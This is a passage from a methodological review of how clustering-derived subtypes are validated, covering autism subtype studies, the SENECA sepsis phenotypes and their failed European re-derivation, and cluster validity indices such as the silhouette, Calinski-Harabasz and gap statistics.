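The remaining strategies need additional variables. In one external validation, researchers grouped children by age, cognitive ability and everyday functioning, then compared the groups on a checklist of autistic behaviour. A parallel validation by Ozonoff and colleagues used four measures of when symptoms first appeared, three rated by parents and one by an examiner. The parents' ratings and the examiner's gave different numbers of subtypes. Researchers could do this check more easily by splitting a long questionnaire at random and clustering on each half, but the reviewers knew of nobody who had done so. For predictive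 validation, two teams grouped children at age two and tested whether the groups predicted their diagnosis at four.

The reviewers turned the seven strategies into the Subtyping Validation Checklist (SUVAC), which also covers whether the researchers stated their predictions before the analysis. The checklist is meant for planning and judging studies and has no pass mark. Most of its questions also apply to features found inside AI models.

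### Failed subtypes and untested ones

About nine in ten of the studies did not test their subtypes on a second sample, and 97 per cent did not repeat the analysis on the same people later. Because the studies used so many different sets of measurements, later ones seldom repeated earlier ones. Most of these subtypes therefore went untested, rather than failing to replicate.

The subtypes of Georgiades and colleagues are different because the team tested them again, and they did not return. The original three groups may have been an accident of the sample, or the children may have changed between diagnosis and age six. Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues point out that the best interval between tests depends on what a researcher wants to learn. If the same subtypes return after ten years, that strongly supports them, but their disappearance over that time proves little. If they disappear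 within a few weeks, development can't be the reason, and the subtypes are probably too unstable to be useful.

Comparisons between studies raise similar doubts. Seven studies clustered autistic children on the same diagnostic interview and found between two and five subtypes. The reviewers could not trace the differences to the statistical method or the number of variables, but they didn't treat the differences as a refutation, since the studies may have recruited different kinds of children. Even studies that find the same number of subtypes can disagree about what the subtypes are. Three studies that followed scores for everyday skills over time each found two subtypes, but the group that started lower improved, declined or stayed level depending on the study.

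### Why the most common check is weak

Researchers did external validation in 88 per cent of the studies, but they most often compared the subtypes by age, and frequently by sex. One study grouped infants by their behaviour on video and found that its four subtypes differed in age. The subtypes could be different forms of autism that doctors notice at different ages, or stages that all the children pass through. A difference in age can also arise from recruitment, if one clinic sends older children than another. The reviewers conclude that differences in age and sex arguably neither confirm nor refute subtypes.

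Few studies explained what their comparisons implied for the subtypes. Two of the reviewers add in *Validating autism subtypes*, a general-audience article in The Transmitter, that few authors stated what result would have counted against their subtypes.

Researchers also often compared subtypes with diagnoses, and some interpreted the result in favor of the subtypes whether or not the two matched. Kong and colleagues and Oh and colleagues each clustered people by gene expression and found two subtypes. In one study, these corresponded to autistic children and their unaffected siblings, and in the other, to autistic people and controls. Both teams took the match as support for the subtypes. Verté and colleagues clustered children on a communication checklist and found three subtypes that did not match the diagnoses then in use, such as autism and Asperger syndrome. They took the mismatch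 as evidence against the diagnoses. Rommelse and colleagues reasoned the same way when four subtypes based on cognitive tests did not match the labels of autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Any of these readings may be right, and a good subtype might reveal that a diagnosis is wrong. But if researchers count a match as support for the subtypes and blame a mismatch on the diagnoses, no result can count against the subtypes, so the comparison does not test them. Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues recommend that researchers register their expectations in advance. Researchers who predict a match must then accept a mismatch as a failure, or at least explain openly why they have changed their minds.

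A better variable than age would help, but if it correlates with the measurements used for clustering, the subtypes will tend to differ on it even if they are not distinct. The reviewers reply that subtypes can contain information that the individual measurements lack. For example, children might be anxious when their language and motor skills are far apart, whichever is better, and calm when the two are similar. Anxiety may then correlate with neither skill, yet it will differ between subtypes defined by the combination. A study has to show this by comparing the subtypes with the original scores. The reviewers suggest choosing variables that correlate moderately with the clustering measurements, because a very high correlation makes the test circular and a correlation of zero often means that the variable is irrelevant.

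### Subtypes that were steps in severity

In an earlier review of 17 studies up to 2001, Beglinger and Smith noticed that autism subtypes tended to line up from least to most affected. The same pattern appears among the seven studies that used the diagnostic interview. Three of them, including those by Georgiades and Verté, reported that their subtypes differed mainly in severity. Such subtypes pass external validation easily, because people with more severe autism differ from others in many ways. But in each of two studies that found four subtypes, at least one subtype differed in kind.

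Eight of the 156 studies used factor mixture models, which can directly compare a set of subtypes with a continuous dimension, or with subtypes whose members also vary along a dimension. Taxometric analysis is a separate family of tests designed to tell categories from dimensions. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered review of its use in autism, ADHD and language disorders, describes that use as still limited.

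In *Functional connectivity subtypes associate robustly with ASD diagnosis*, Urchs, Tam and colleagues (2022) examined whether a label or a score describes a person more reliably, using brain scans of 388 males, half of them with autism spectrum disorder (ASD). They ran hierarchical clustering separately for each of 18 brain networks and found 87 connectivity subtypes, typically five per network. Each person received a discrete label for the subtype they were clustered into, and continuous scores for how strongly their own connectivity map correlated with the average map of each subtype.

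The team tested the labels by repeating the clustering on random halves of the sample. On average, only 22 per cent of the people who shared a subtype with a given person in one half did so again in another. Chance alone would give 20 per cent with five equal groups, if the count covers only people who were in both halves. The average maps of the subtypes were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.65 between the best-matching maps from different halves.

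The team scanned people more than once to check whether their continuous scores stayed the same. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when people keep the same scores from scan to scan and near 0 when scores vary as much within a person as between people. For single scans, the correlation was 0.46 in a sample of autistic and non-autistic males and 0.57 in a second sample, from the general population. Averaging four scans raised it to 0.80 in the second sample. But when the subtypes came from one sample and the people from another, it fell to 0.33, which the team rates as poor.

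Urchs and colleagues conclude that continuous scores are more robust than discrete labels. This is expected, because a tiny change can move a person across the border between two subtypes, as with the depression biotypes. But the experiment does not compare the two fairly, because it tested the labels with a new clustering and the scores only with a new scan, keeping the subtypes fixed. A fairer test would also recalculate the scores after each new clustering.

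Autistic and non-autistic people had different average scores on 11 of the 87 subtypes. When the team scored 300 other males on the same 11 subtypes, all the differences were in the same direction, but on average they were 63 per cent as large, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Within the autistic group, the scores showed no relation to symptom severity on a standard assessment. The team had expected different brain networks to yield different kinds of autism, but the 11 subtypes largely reflected the same dimension of connectivity.

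### Four classes in 5,392 children

In *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025) went well beyond the usual checks. They applied a mixture model, which works on the same principle as latent class analysis, to 239 items from questionnaires and developmental histories of 5,392 autistic children in SPARK, a large American study. The model divided the children into four classes, which the team then compared in seven areas, such as social communication, anxiety and developmental delay.

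| Class | Children | Profile relative to other autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate challenges | 1,860 | Fewer difficulties in all seven areas |
| Broadly affected | 554 | More difficulties in all seven areas |
| Social/behavioral | 1,976 | More social, attention, behaviour and anxiety problems, without developmental delay |
| Mixed ASD with DD (developmental delay) | 1,002 | Marked developmental delay, with a mixed picture elsewhere |

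The first two classes, which contain 45 per cent of the children, look like steps in severity. The other two don't fit on a single scale, since one has more anxiety and the other more delay. The children therefore vary in at least two ways, but they could do so without boundaries between classes.

The team chose four classes partly by judgement. They fitted models with one to twelve classes and compared them on several statistical measures, but found no single clear indicator of the best number, so clinicians helped to choose the version that made most sense. Models of this kind usually assume that the items are unrelated within a class. If children vary along a continuum, their answers will be correlated, and the model will need several classes to account for that. A better fit with four classes than with one is therefore weak evidence that the children fall into separate groups.

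To check stability, the team refitted the model 100 times on random halves of the sample, and they reported that it was highly robust. They also used a second cohort of 861 children, assessed by trained clinicians. They trained a model on the SPARK children, using the 108 items available in both cohorts, and used it to sort the new children into the four classes. The class profiles in the two cohorts had a correlation of 0.927. The paper also mentions training a separate model on the second cohort, but its methods section describes only the sorting.

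Litman and colleagues compared this correlation with two null models. They shuffled the new children's class labels 10,000 times for the first, and for the second they shuffled the SPARK data 1,000 times and trained a model on each shuffled version. The correlation was never as high as in the real data. This shows that the items relate to one another in much the same way in both cohorts, even though different people filled in the questionnaires. It doesn't show that there are four classes, just as Drysdale's left-out patients didn't show that there were four biotypes. Testing whether the classes exist would require a null model that keeps the correlations between items but contains no classes.

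One of the two kinds of external evidence is medical histories, which the model had not used. They fitted the classes well. For example, ADHD and depression were more common in the Social/behavioral class. The team concedes that these diagnoses are not fully independent of the questionnaires, since both describe the same behaviour.

The genetic data are a more independent check. The team looked for damaging variants in the genes of 2,013 of the children and 1,013 siblings without autism. The Broadly affected class had the most new variants (those found in the child but in neither parent), 1.66 times as many as the siblings. The Mixed ASD with DD class was the only one with a significant excess of rare inherited variants. The classes also differed in when the affected genes are most active. In the Social/behavioral class, the affected genes tended to be more active after birth, which fits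 the children's near-normal early milestones and later diagnosis.

These findings make it hard to dismiss the classes as noise, but some of the differences between classes are modest. The Broadly affected class had only 145 children with this kind of genetic data, and its excess of new variants over the other classes was significant only under a lenient threshold that allows 10 per cent false discoveries. Researchers already knew that damaging variants are associated with intellectual disability, so classes that differ in developmental delay should differ genetically too. To show that the classes add information, a study would have to find that they predict a child's variants better than the child's scores in the seven areas do.

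Litman and colleagues checked two items on the checklist, separation and external variables, and at least partly checked a third, independent replication. Their paper does not report clustering the children again at a later age, repeating the analysis with different questionnaires, or using the classes to predict later outcomes. Parents who learn their child's class would probably care most about that prediction.

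### Two connectivity subtypes, by way of mice

In *Autism subtypes identified using cross-species functional connectivity analyses* (2026), Pagani, Zerbi and colleagues first scanned the brains of 20 kinds of mice, most of them with a mutation linked to autism, and compared each kind with ordinary mice. Hierarchical clustering split the 20 into 11 with mostly reduced connectivity and 9 with mostly increased connectivity. The team chose two clusters because seven of 16 validity indices indicated that number, and because a finer division left one cluster with only two kinds of mice.

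The team clustered only the mice. They then took the brain regions most affected in each mouse cluster and looked for autistic people whose connectivity in the matching regions was more than one standard deviation below or above the average of non-autistic people. Of 940 autistic people, 7.9 per cent fell into the low-connectivity subtype, 17.2 per cent into the high-connectivity subtype, and the other three quarters into neither.

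These subtypes have boundaries because the researchers set a cut-off. On any single bell-shaped measure, about 16 per cent of people lie more than one standard deviation above the average. Whether 17.2 per cent is high depends on how many of the 1,036 non-autistic people in the study would pass the same cut-off, and the main text does not give that figure.

The team had set aside 196 of the autistic people as a replication sample. The same rule selected similar proportions of them, and the average brain maps of those selected resembled the earlier maps, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.70. Some resemblance was inevitable, since the rule selects people for high or low connectivity in particular regions. The rest of the map could have differed, so the result shows a repeatable relationship between connectivity in those regions and connectivity elsewhere in the brain. But the same relationship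 would appear if autistic people varied along a continuum instead of falling into distinct subtypes.

The two subtypes differed slightly in symptoms. Among the 125 people with a severity score, those with high connectivity averaged 7.1 on a ten-point scale and those with low connectivity 6.1. The subtypes did not differ significantly in repetitive behaviour, age or IQ.

The paper's main claim is about mechanism, linking low connectivity to genes involved in synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and high connectivity to immune system genes, in both mice and people. In people, the team searched for genes whose activity across the brain resembled each subtype's map. The gene activity data came from six donated brains, not from the people scanned, so the study did not test whether anyone in the high-connectivity subtype has an immune problem. Before comparing the two subtypes' gene lists,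 the team also removed the genes that appeared on both. In the human data, they removed 2,193 genes, about half of each list. That is reasonable when looking for differences, but it makes the subtypes look more separate than the full lists would.

The mouse data are still valuable because researchers know which mutation each animal has. Researchers could test the findings directly in people by scanning carriers of the same mutations and checking whether their connectivity differs in the same direction as in the mice. Pagani and colleagues describe the subtypes as observational for now and ask for substantial further validation before any clinical use.

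### Clusters that replicated without matching diagnoses

*Characterizing replicability in the clustering structure of brain morphology in autism* (*Translational Psychiatry*, 2025) focused on replication. It used brain scans of 747 young people in Ontario and 582 in New York. Some were autistic, others had ADHD or obsessive compulsive disorder, and some had no diagnosis. The researchers clustered them by the volume, surface area and thickness of the cortex and the volume of structures beneath it.

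Two clusters appeared in both Ontario and New York, on all four measures, and in males and females separately. The same brain regions distinguished the clusters in both places, to almost the same degree. Few studies in the 2021 review had attempted this much replication.

The parallel validation went less well. Clustering by cortical volume and by surface area gave largely the same groups, as did clustering by cortical thickness and by the volume of the deeper structures, but the other pairs of measures gave different groups. A person's cluster therefore depended on which aspect of the brain the researchers measured, much as the groupings in Hannon and colleagues' comparison depended on the choice of measurements. K-means also produced two repeatable clusters from Pinto and colleagues' elongated cloud, so people who vary smoothly in brain size or thickness might give the same result.

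The clusters did not align with any diagnosis in either sample, and their links to behaviour replicated only for males and for the deeper structures, under one of the two types of analysis. The mismatch with diagnosis counts against the clusters if we follow the reasoning of Kong and colleagues, but against the diagnoses if we follow that of Rommelse and colleagues. Researchers could test whether the clusters are more useful than the diagnoses by registering a prediction in advance about the children's later development or response to treatment.

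## How did the sepsis phenotypes pass validation in 2019 and fail it in 2026?

Sepsis kills about 11 million people a year. Doctors treat the infection and support the failing organs, but no drug aimed at the body's harmful response to the infection has proved successful. One possible reason is that sepsis is several conditions, so a drug may help some patients but harm others, and show no overall benefit in a trial. Researchers have therefore searched patient data for subtypes of sepsis, which they call phenotypes.

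The best-known sepsis phenotypes come from the SENECA project (Sepsis Endotyping in Emergency Care). Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues described four of them and reported finding them again in a second database, a group of pneumonia patients and three clinical trials (*Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, 2019). Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues ran nearly the same procedure on patients in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo and got different groups (*Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, June 2026). Most of the 2019 checks could not have found different groups, because they sorted new patients into the existing ones instead of looking for groups again.

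### Four groups from 29 measurements

Seymour and colleagues used the electronic records of 20,189 emergency patients who met the definition of sepsis within six hours of arriving at one of 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012. The definition required that doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and that the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction. For each patient, the team extracted 29 variables, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood tests for inflammation and organ damage. They filled in missing values by multiple imputation, predicting each one several times from the patient's other measurements to allow for uncertainty.

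They then used consensus clustering, which repeats a clustering on many random subsets of the patients. When Yoon and colleagues reproduced the method, they drew 80 per cent of the patients 20 times and ran k-means on each draw. For every pair of patients i and j, the procedure calculates

M(i, j) = (draws in which i and j share a cluster) / (draws that include both)

A pair scores 1 if it always ends up together and 0 if it never does. A final round of clustering uses M as a measure of similarity to produce the groups. Researchers usually try several values of k and prefer one for which most values of M are close to 0 or 1. Combining the rounds makes the result less dependent on a few unusual patients or a poor starting guess, but high consensus can also occur in data without groups.

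Seymour and colleagues chose four groups after considering group sizes, plots of M, and whether members of the same group had consensus values above 0.8. That threshold alone does not determine the number of groups. *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients* covers 348 patients in China. Its solutions with two, three and four clusters all passed the threshold, and the researchers chose three on other grounds.

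| Phenotype | Share of patients | Typical features | Died in hospital | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal blood tests, least organ dysfunction | 2% | 5% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, kidney dysfunction | 5% | 13% |
| γ | 27% | More inflammation, higher temperature, low albumin | 15% | 24% |
| δ | 13% | Low blood pressure, high lactate, liver damage | 32% | 40% |

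The team argued that the phenotypes differed in more than severity, although the mortality figures look like a severity scale. Patients in β and γ had similar average scores for organ failure, 3.5 and 4.0 on a 24-point scale, but quite different medical problems. However, when the team divided trial patients into quarters by an established severity score, mortality varied about as much between the quarters as between the phenotypes.

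### What the 2019 checks could detect

To see whether the groups would reappear, Seymour and colleagues applied latent class analysis to the same patients. Four classes again fitted best, with characteristics similar to those of the original groups. The researchers also repeated the consensus clustering on 43,086 patients who came to the same 12 hospitals in 2013 and 2014, and found a similar number of groups with similar sizes and profiles.

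This second analysis was a re-derivation and the most demanding check in the paper, but the new patients came from the same hospitals and record system. The main text also doesn't report how many of them would have received the same label under the old and new groupings. At least one group seems to have changed, judging by mortality. The share of γ patients who died within 28 days fell from 24 per cent in the first database to 9 per cent in the second, the same as in α. Overall mortality fell much less, from about 17 to 12 per cent.

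The team did not cluster the 583 pneumonia patients or the 4,737 trial patients at all. They calculated how far each patient was from the centre of each original phenotype and assigned the patient to the nearest:

label(x) = the k that minimises ‖x − μₖ‖

Here x is the patient's measurements and μₖ is the centre of phenotype k. This rule gives every patient one of the four old labels, so it can't reveal a fifth group or show that there are no groups. It would sort random numbers into phenotypes too. Patients given a label will also tend to resemble the original phenotype on the clustering variables, because the rule assigns labels by that resemblance. For example, δ has a high average lactate, so patients close to its centre tend to have high lactate. Seymour and colleagues reported that all four phenotypes were present in the new cohorts with largely the same clinical characteristics, but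 the rule makes that result likely.

Measurements that the rule doesn't use are better evidence. Of 27 blood markers of the body's response to infection, 23 differed between phenotypes in at least one of the four studies, although the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. The median level of interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal, was three to eight times as high in δ as in α. Mortality was also highest in δ in every cohort and trial. A patient's values on the 29 variables are therefore related to biology and survival, but they would be even if patients varied continuously rather than forming distinct groups.

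The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When researchers run new text through a trained SAE, it describes the model's activations using the dictionary it has already learned, so seeing the old features activate doesn't mean they have been found again. To re-derive the features, researchers would have to train a new dictionary and compare it with the old one.

### Simulated trials with a different mix of patients

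Seymour and colleagues also tested whether the mix of phenotypes in a trial could change its result. They drew patients at random from the data of three completed trials, varied the share of each phenotype, and recorded the result a trial with those patients would have had. They repeated this 10,000 times for each mix.

| Trial and treatment | Simulated results with the actual mix | Simulated results with a changed mix |
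|---|---|---|
| ProCESS: early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for early resuscitation | 0% benefit, 15% harm | Mostly α: 35% benefit. Half δ: over 60% harm |
| ACCESS: eritoran, a drug that blocks an immune receptor | 0% benefit, 9% harm | 44% δ: 29% harm |
| PROWESS: activated protein C, which acts against clotting and inflammation | 82% benefit | Mostly α: 50% no difference |

These results suggest that a treatment that failed in a general trial might help one phenotype and harm another. But the simulations reuse patients from the original trials, so they magnify any differences in those trials, including those due to chance. When the team tested directly whether the effect of treatment depended on phenotype, they found a significant interaction only in ProCESS. The PROWESS result may simply reflect that few α patients die, so a trial made up mostly of them has few deaths to prevent.

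When the team repeated the ProCESS simulations with the severity quarters in place of the phenotypes, the conclusions changed less than they had with the phenotypes, so the phenotypes may carry information about treatment that severity alone does not. *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis*, a review, lists other reported differences. Patients in γ benefited from activated protein C, and those in δ from vilobelimab, an antibody. Both groups benefited from Xuebijing, a Chinese herbal injection. Since γ and δ also had the highest mortality in the original data, some of these differences could reflect how ill the patients were.

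### The same procedure in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo

Yoon and colleagues applied SENECA's definition of sepsis to 48,246 hospital visits: 30,865 in Stockholm, 15,575 in Oxford and 1,806 in Oslo. They used the same variables where they could, and the original team helped them and shared its models. They ran consensus clustering separately in each city, fixing the number of clusters at four to reproduce SENECA's method. They then gave every patient two labels, one from the nearest local cluster centre and one from the nearest SENECA cluster centre, and measured how well the labels agreed.

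The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between local and SENECA labels was 0.21 in Stockholm, 0.26 in Oxford and 0.27 in Oslo. Cohen's kappa, which the team calculated after matching the local groups to SENECA's as closely as possible, was 0.32, 0.40 and 0.37, respectively. Agreement was better than chance but far too low to treat the two sets of labels as interchangeable.

The table below compares the results of the two procedures on the same patients. Each row lists four groups in order, either α to δ or their closest local matches.

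| Patients | How they were grouped | Size of the groups (%) | Deaths within 28 days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Original clustering | 33, 27, 27, 13 | 5, 13, 24, 40 |
| Stockholm | Nearest SENECA centre | 34, 26, 28, 12 | 5, 13, 19, 33 |
| Stockholm | New clustering | 46, 30, 15, 10 | 8, 23, 8, 25 |
| Oxford | Nearest SENECA centre | 33, 27, 28, 12 | 7, 14, 12, 21 |
| Oxford | New clustering | 40, 37, 8, 15 | 9, 15, 9, 14 |
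| Oslo | Nearest SENECA centre | 35, 25, 28, 13 | 10, 19, 18, 44 |
| Oslo | New clustering | 49, 29, 13, 9 | 9, 25, 30, 35 |

Assigning each patient to the nearest SENECA cluster centre reproduced the group sizes from Pennsylvania almost exactly in all three cities. From this test alone, the team could have reported that the four phenotypes existed in Europe and that δ was again the most deadly. The sizes probably match partly because the team rescaled each city's measurements to a local average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the four centres in roughly the same position relative to the local patients.

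The new clusterings divided the patients differently, but their groups also differed in mortality, which ranged from 8 to 25 per cent in Stockholm and from 9 to 35 per cent in Oslo. Yoon and colleagues would expect this from any partition of such data. Many of the variables measure how badly the organs are working, so almost any way of grouping patients by them will separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients. A difference in mortality is therefore weak evidence that the boundaries between groups are in the right place.

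Some of SENECA's groups had counterparts. Every city had a group with kidney dysfunction, somewhat like β, and Stockholm and Oxford each had one with liver dysfunction and high lactate, like δ. No city had a group like γ. Instead, Stockholm and Oxford each had a group of younger patients with very low white blood cell and platelet counts, and Oslo had one with reduced consciousness.

Yoon and colleagues report little consistency between the three cities, but the groups found in Stockholm and Oxford matched fairly well, with an ARI between 0.54 and 0.60 depending on which patients and variables the team used. Oslo's ARI with the other two was between 0.32 and 0.37. So the method can find similar groups in two countries, although those groups differed from SENECA's.

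It seems paradoxical to the team that the phenotypes passed in 2019 with trial and pneumonia patients, who arguably differ more from SENECA's original patients than European emergency patients do. The team sensibly concludes that researchers need to validate phenotypes in several cohorts, but the difference between the tests explains most of the paradox. Seymour and colleagues had only sorted the trial and pneumonia patients into the phenotypes, and the phenotypes also passed that kind of test with the European patients.

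### Why the groups might have changed

Missing data are one possible cause. In SENECA, 21 of the 29 variables were missing more than 20 per cent of their values, and 12 were missing more than half. The European records were more complete, with 13 variables over the 20 per cent mark in Stockholm and eight in Oxford. Imputed values are predictions, so clusters in heavily imputed data may partly reflect the imputation model. Doctors are also more likely to order some tests when they suspect a problem, which makes the gaps hard to fill correctly. However, Seymour and colleagues got similar groups when they left out the variables with the most missing data, so missing data are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

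The European team also had to replace some variables. SENECA used the percentage of bands, immature white blood cells that often increase in severe infections. Yoon and colleagues substituted the percentage of all neutrophils, which include bands. The median was 7 per cent for bands in SENECA and above 80 per cent for neutrophils in Europe. A low neutrophil percentage was typical of the low-count groups in Stockholm and Oxford, so the substitution may have helped to create them. But low platelet counts, which SENECA had also measured, were even more typical of those groups.

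Oslo's poor agreement with the other cities is more likely due to which patients its records covered than to the three variables it lacked altogether. The records covered only patients whom a medical or sepsis response team had seen on arrival, and agreement remained poor when the researchers used only the 26 variables available everywhere.

Patients may also have arrived at different stages of the illness. Both studies used data from the first hours in hospital, and people in one country may wait longer than those in another before they seek help or see a doctor. A patient who looks like α on arrival might look like δ the next day. If the phenotypes are partly stages, hospitals that see patients earlier will find different groups from those that see them later, even if the illness is the same.

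Another possibility is that four is the wrong number of clusters. The statistician Frank Harrell warns in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters* (2024) that algorithms easily get the number of clusters wrong, even in tests where the true number is known. Suppose that all four SENECA phenotypes exist in Stockholm, along with a fifth type, the low-count patients, who have very few white cells and platelets. With k fixed at four, k-means might give the fifth type its own cluster and merge two of the others. Yoon and colleagues did not try other values of k. Running their analysis with five clusters would show whether γ comes back.

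There may also be no separate groups. If patients vary continuously, k-means will place its boundaries according to the mix of patients at each hospital. The groups would then change from city to city while still differing in mortality, as they did in Europe. This fits the results well, but so do several of the other explanations. A null model with the same correlations but no groups would help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper's main text reports one.

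Other sepsis data also show little separation between groups. *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, a study of Chinese critical-care patients, tried two to eight clusters and chose three, which had the highest silhouette score, 0.26. Dinga and colleagues found a higher score, 0.34, in depression data that could have come from a single distribution with no clusters, although scores from different data sets are not strictly comparable.

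### Continuous axes

Yoon and colleagues cite a 2023 study that supports the continuous view. Researchers clustered 63,547 sepsis patients from six cohorts, using 27 clustering schemes. They used normalised mutual information to measure how well the results carried over. This measure is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The median ranged from 0.08 to 0.54.

The researchers also applied principal component analysis, which looks for directions of variation instead of groups. It finds the weighted sum of the variables that differs most from patient to patient:

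w₁ = the w that maximises Var(Xw), with ‖w‖ = 1

X is the table of standardised measurements, with one row per patient, and w contains the weights. The method then finds the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variables were related in much the same way in all six cohorts. The researchers called the first two directions the shock axis and the SIRS axis, after the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, whose signs include fever and a fast pulse. Each patient has a position on both axes instead of belonging to one group, and the researchers concluded that these positions describe sepsis better than exclusive subtypes do.

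Principal component analysis always returns axes, just as k-means always returns clusters, so finding axes is not evidence that sepsis is continuous. Real clusters could produce the same axes, for example if mild and severe cases formed two groups along a line. Some of the correlations unsurprisingly recur, since low blood pressure and high lactate go together in shock everywhere. Still, the axes carried over between cohorts much better than the cluster labels, which is a practical reason to prefer them.

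Intensive care data point to the same weakness in the labels. *Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* (2025) assigned the SENECA phenotypes to more than 52,000 patients in four databases. In the three Dutch databases, between 49 and 65 per cent of patients were γ, and α and β each made up 6 per cent or less. In the American database, each phenotype made up about a quarter of the patients. Few mild cases reach intensive care, so a shortage of α patients is to be expected. But mortality within α, γ and δ also differed significantly between the databases, so patients with the same label faced different risks depending on the database. When the researchers clustered two of the databases from scratch, the new groups overlapped only moderately with SENECA's.

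The δ phenotype was the easiest to identify. With three blood tests, the researchers could separate δ patients from all others with 85.5 per cent accuracy in one database and 82.9 per cent in another. That would help a trial enrol such patients, but it doesn't show that δ is a separate group, because all three tests are among the variables that define it. *The use of logic for machine learning models in sepsis*, which also builds simple rules for recognising δ, still labels new patients by their distance from the published SENECA centres.

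### How far rival schemes agree

Researchers have proposed more than 100 sepsis subtypes. In 2023, a team compared four of the leading schemes on the same 522 Dutch intensive-care patients. One was SENECA, and another used bicarbonate and two blood proteins to divide patients into hyperinflammatory and hypoinflammatory groups. The other two used gene activity in white blood cells. Mars has four groups, and SRS (sepsis response signatures) has two.

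The team measured agreement with Cramér's V, which can compare schemes with different numbers of groups:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here χ² measures how far the cross-table of the two schemes differs from what we would expect if the schemes were unrelated, n is the number of patients, and m is one less than the number of groups in whichever scheme has fewer. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible. The team used a bias-corrected version.

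| Schemes compared | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| SENECA and SRS | 0.086 |
| SENECA and Mars | 0.091 |
| SENECA and inflammatory groups | 0.366 |
| Mars and SRS | 0.456 |

The two gene-activity schemes agreed best, which fits Hannon and colleagues' finding in depression that the choice of measurements matters more than the choice of algorithm. The comparison put SENECA at a disadvantage, because 97 per cent of these very ill patients were γ or δ, which left little variation in the scheme. Even so, a doctor who knew a patient's SENECA phenotype would have learned almost nothing about their gene-activity group. The review *Pathogen-associated heterogeneity in pulmonary sepsis* warns against treating such schemes as interchangeable and notes that few have been compared on the same patients.

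### Groups that have held up better

The two inflammatory groups have a stronger record of replication than SENECA's four. Researchers first described them in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure that sepsis often causes. According to *Phenotype clustering in health care*, latent class analysis has consistently found the same two groups in several ARDS trials. SENECA's re-derivation in 2019, by contrast, used the same 12 hospitals as the original.

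The groups also differ in outcome. *Pathogen characteristics are key determinants of distinct host response phenotypes of sepsis* reports that 39 per cent of the hyperinflammatory group died within 90 days, compared with 21 per cent of the hypoinflammatory group. But the hyperinflammatory patients were also much sicker, averaging 83.0 on a standard severity score against 52.5. Two groups that differ in severity are easy to reproduce even when patients lie on a continuum, as with the halves of Pinto and colleagues' elongated cloud.

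Patients also move between the inflammatory groups within days. The review of pulmonary sepsis describes one cohort in which the hyperinflammatory share fell from 36.0 per cent on the first day to 6.3 per cent by day 4. Patients who moved to the hypoinflammatory group survived more often than those who stayed. The groups therefore look more like temporary states than types of patient. *Temporal robustness of biomarker-based classification algorithms for sepsis* (2025) found similar instability in groups based on immune markers. At each new measurement, a patient was no longer grouped with about a third of the patients they had been grouped with before. A temporary state can still help doctors choose a treatment if they measure it shortly before giving the drug.

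Researchers who classify sepsis patients by gene activity have tried to merge their competing schemes. In *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis*, Scicluna, Cano-Gamez and colleagues combined samples from 1,122 intensive-care patients in Dutch and British studies. Three research groups each labelled every sample with their own classifier (SRS, Mars and a third scheme), and the team derived three consensus subtypes from these labels.

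Agreement between the schemes suggests that they respond to something in common, but it is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries. All three classifiers used the same gene activity from the same blood samples, and the data included the Dutch project in which researchers had found the Mars groups. The schemes might also divide the same continuum at different points. Earlier results on outcomes are also mixed. The review of pulmonary sepsis describes SRS1 as consistently linked to higher mortality, but the 2023 comparison found no significant difference between SRS1 and SRS2.

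Scicluna and colleagues then checked their consensus subtypes in patients from the VANISH trial and in patients in Uganda. They saw signs that corticosteroids, which doctors often give for septic shock, harmed patients in one of the three subtypes. A new trial could determine each patient's subtype on admission, randomly assign corticosteroids, and test whether the harm recurs in that subtype alone.

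## Can a validity index show that clusters exist?

Several of the medical teams used a validity index to help choose how many groups to use, but the Dutch depression data showed that an index can peak even when there may be no groups. How easily that happens depends on what the index measures.

### What three common indices reward

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a way to display how tight and how well separated clusters are. Each item i gets a score:

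s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the average distance from the item to the rest of its own group, and b(i) is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for an item deep inside a tight, isolated group, 0 for an item midway between two groups, and negative for an item closer to another group than to its own. Papers usually report the average over all items.

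The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the scatter between groups with the scatter within them:

CH(k) = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

For n items in k groups, W is the sum of squared distances from items to their group's centre, which k-means minimises. B is the sum of squared distances from the group centres to the centre of all the data, with each group's distance counted once per member. The index is higher when the group centres lie far apart relative to the spread around them. It also grows with the number of items, so values from large and small studies are not comparable.

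W alone can't be used to choose k, because it keeps falling as k rises. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, therefore compared it with the W of reference data that contain no clusters. Their gap statistic is

Gap(k) = average of log W*ₖ − log Wₖ

where W*ₖ comes from dividing the reference data into k groups. The gap is large when the real groups are tighter than groups carved out of structureless data. The researcher picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error.

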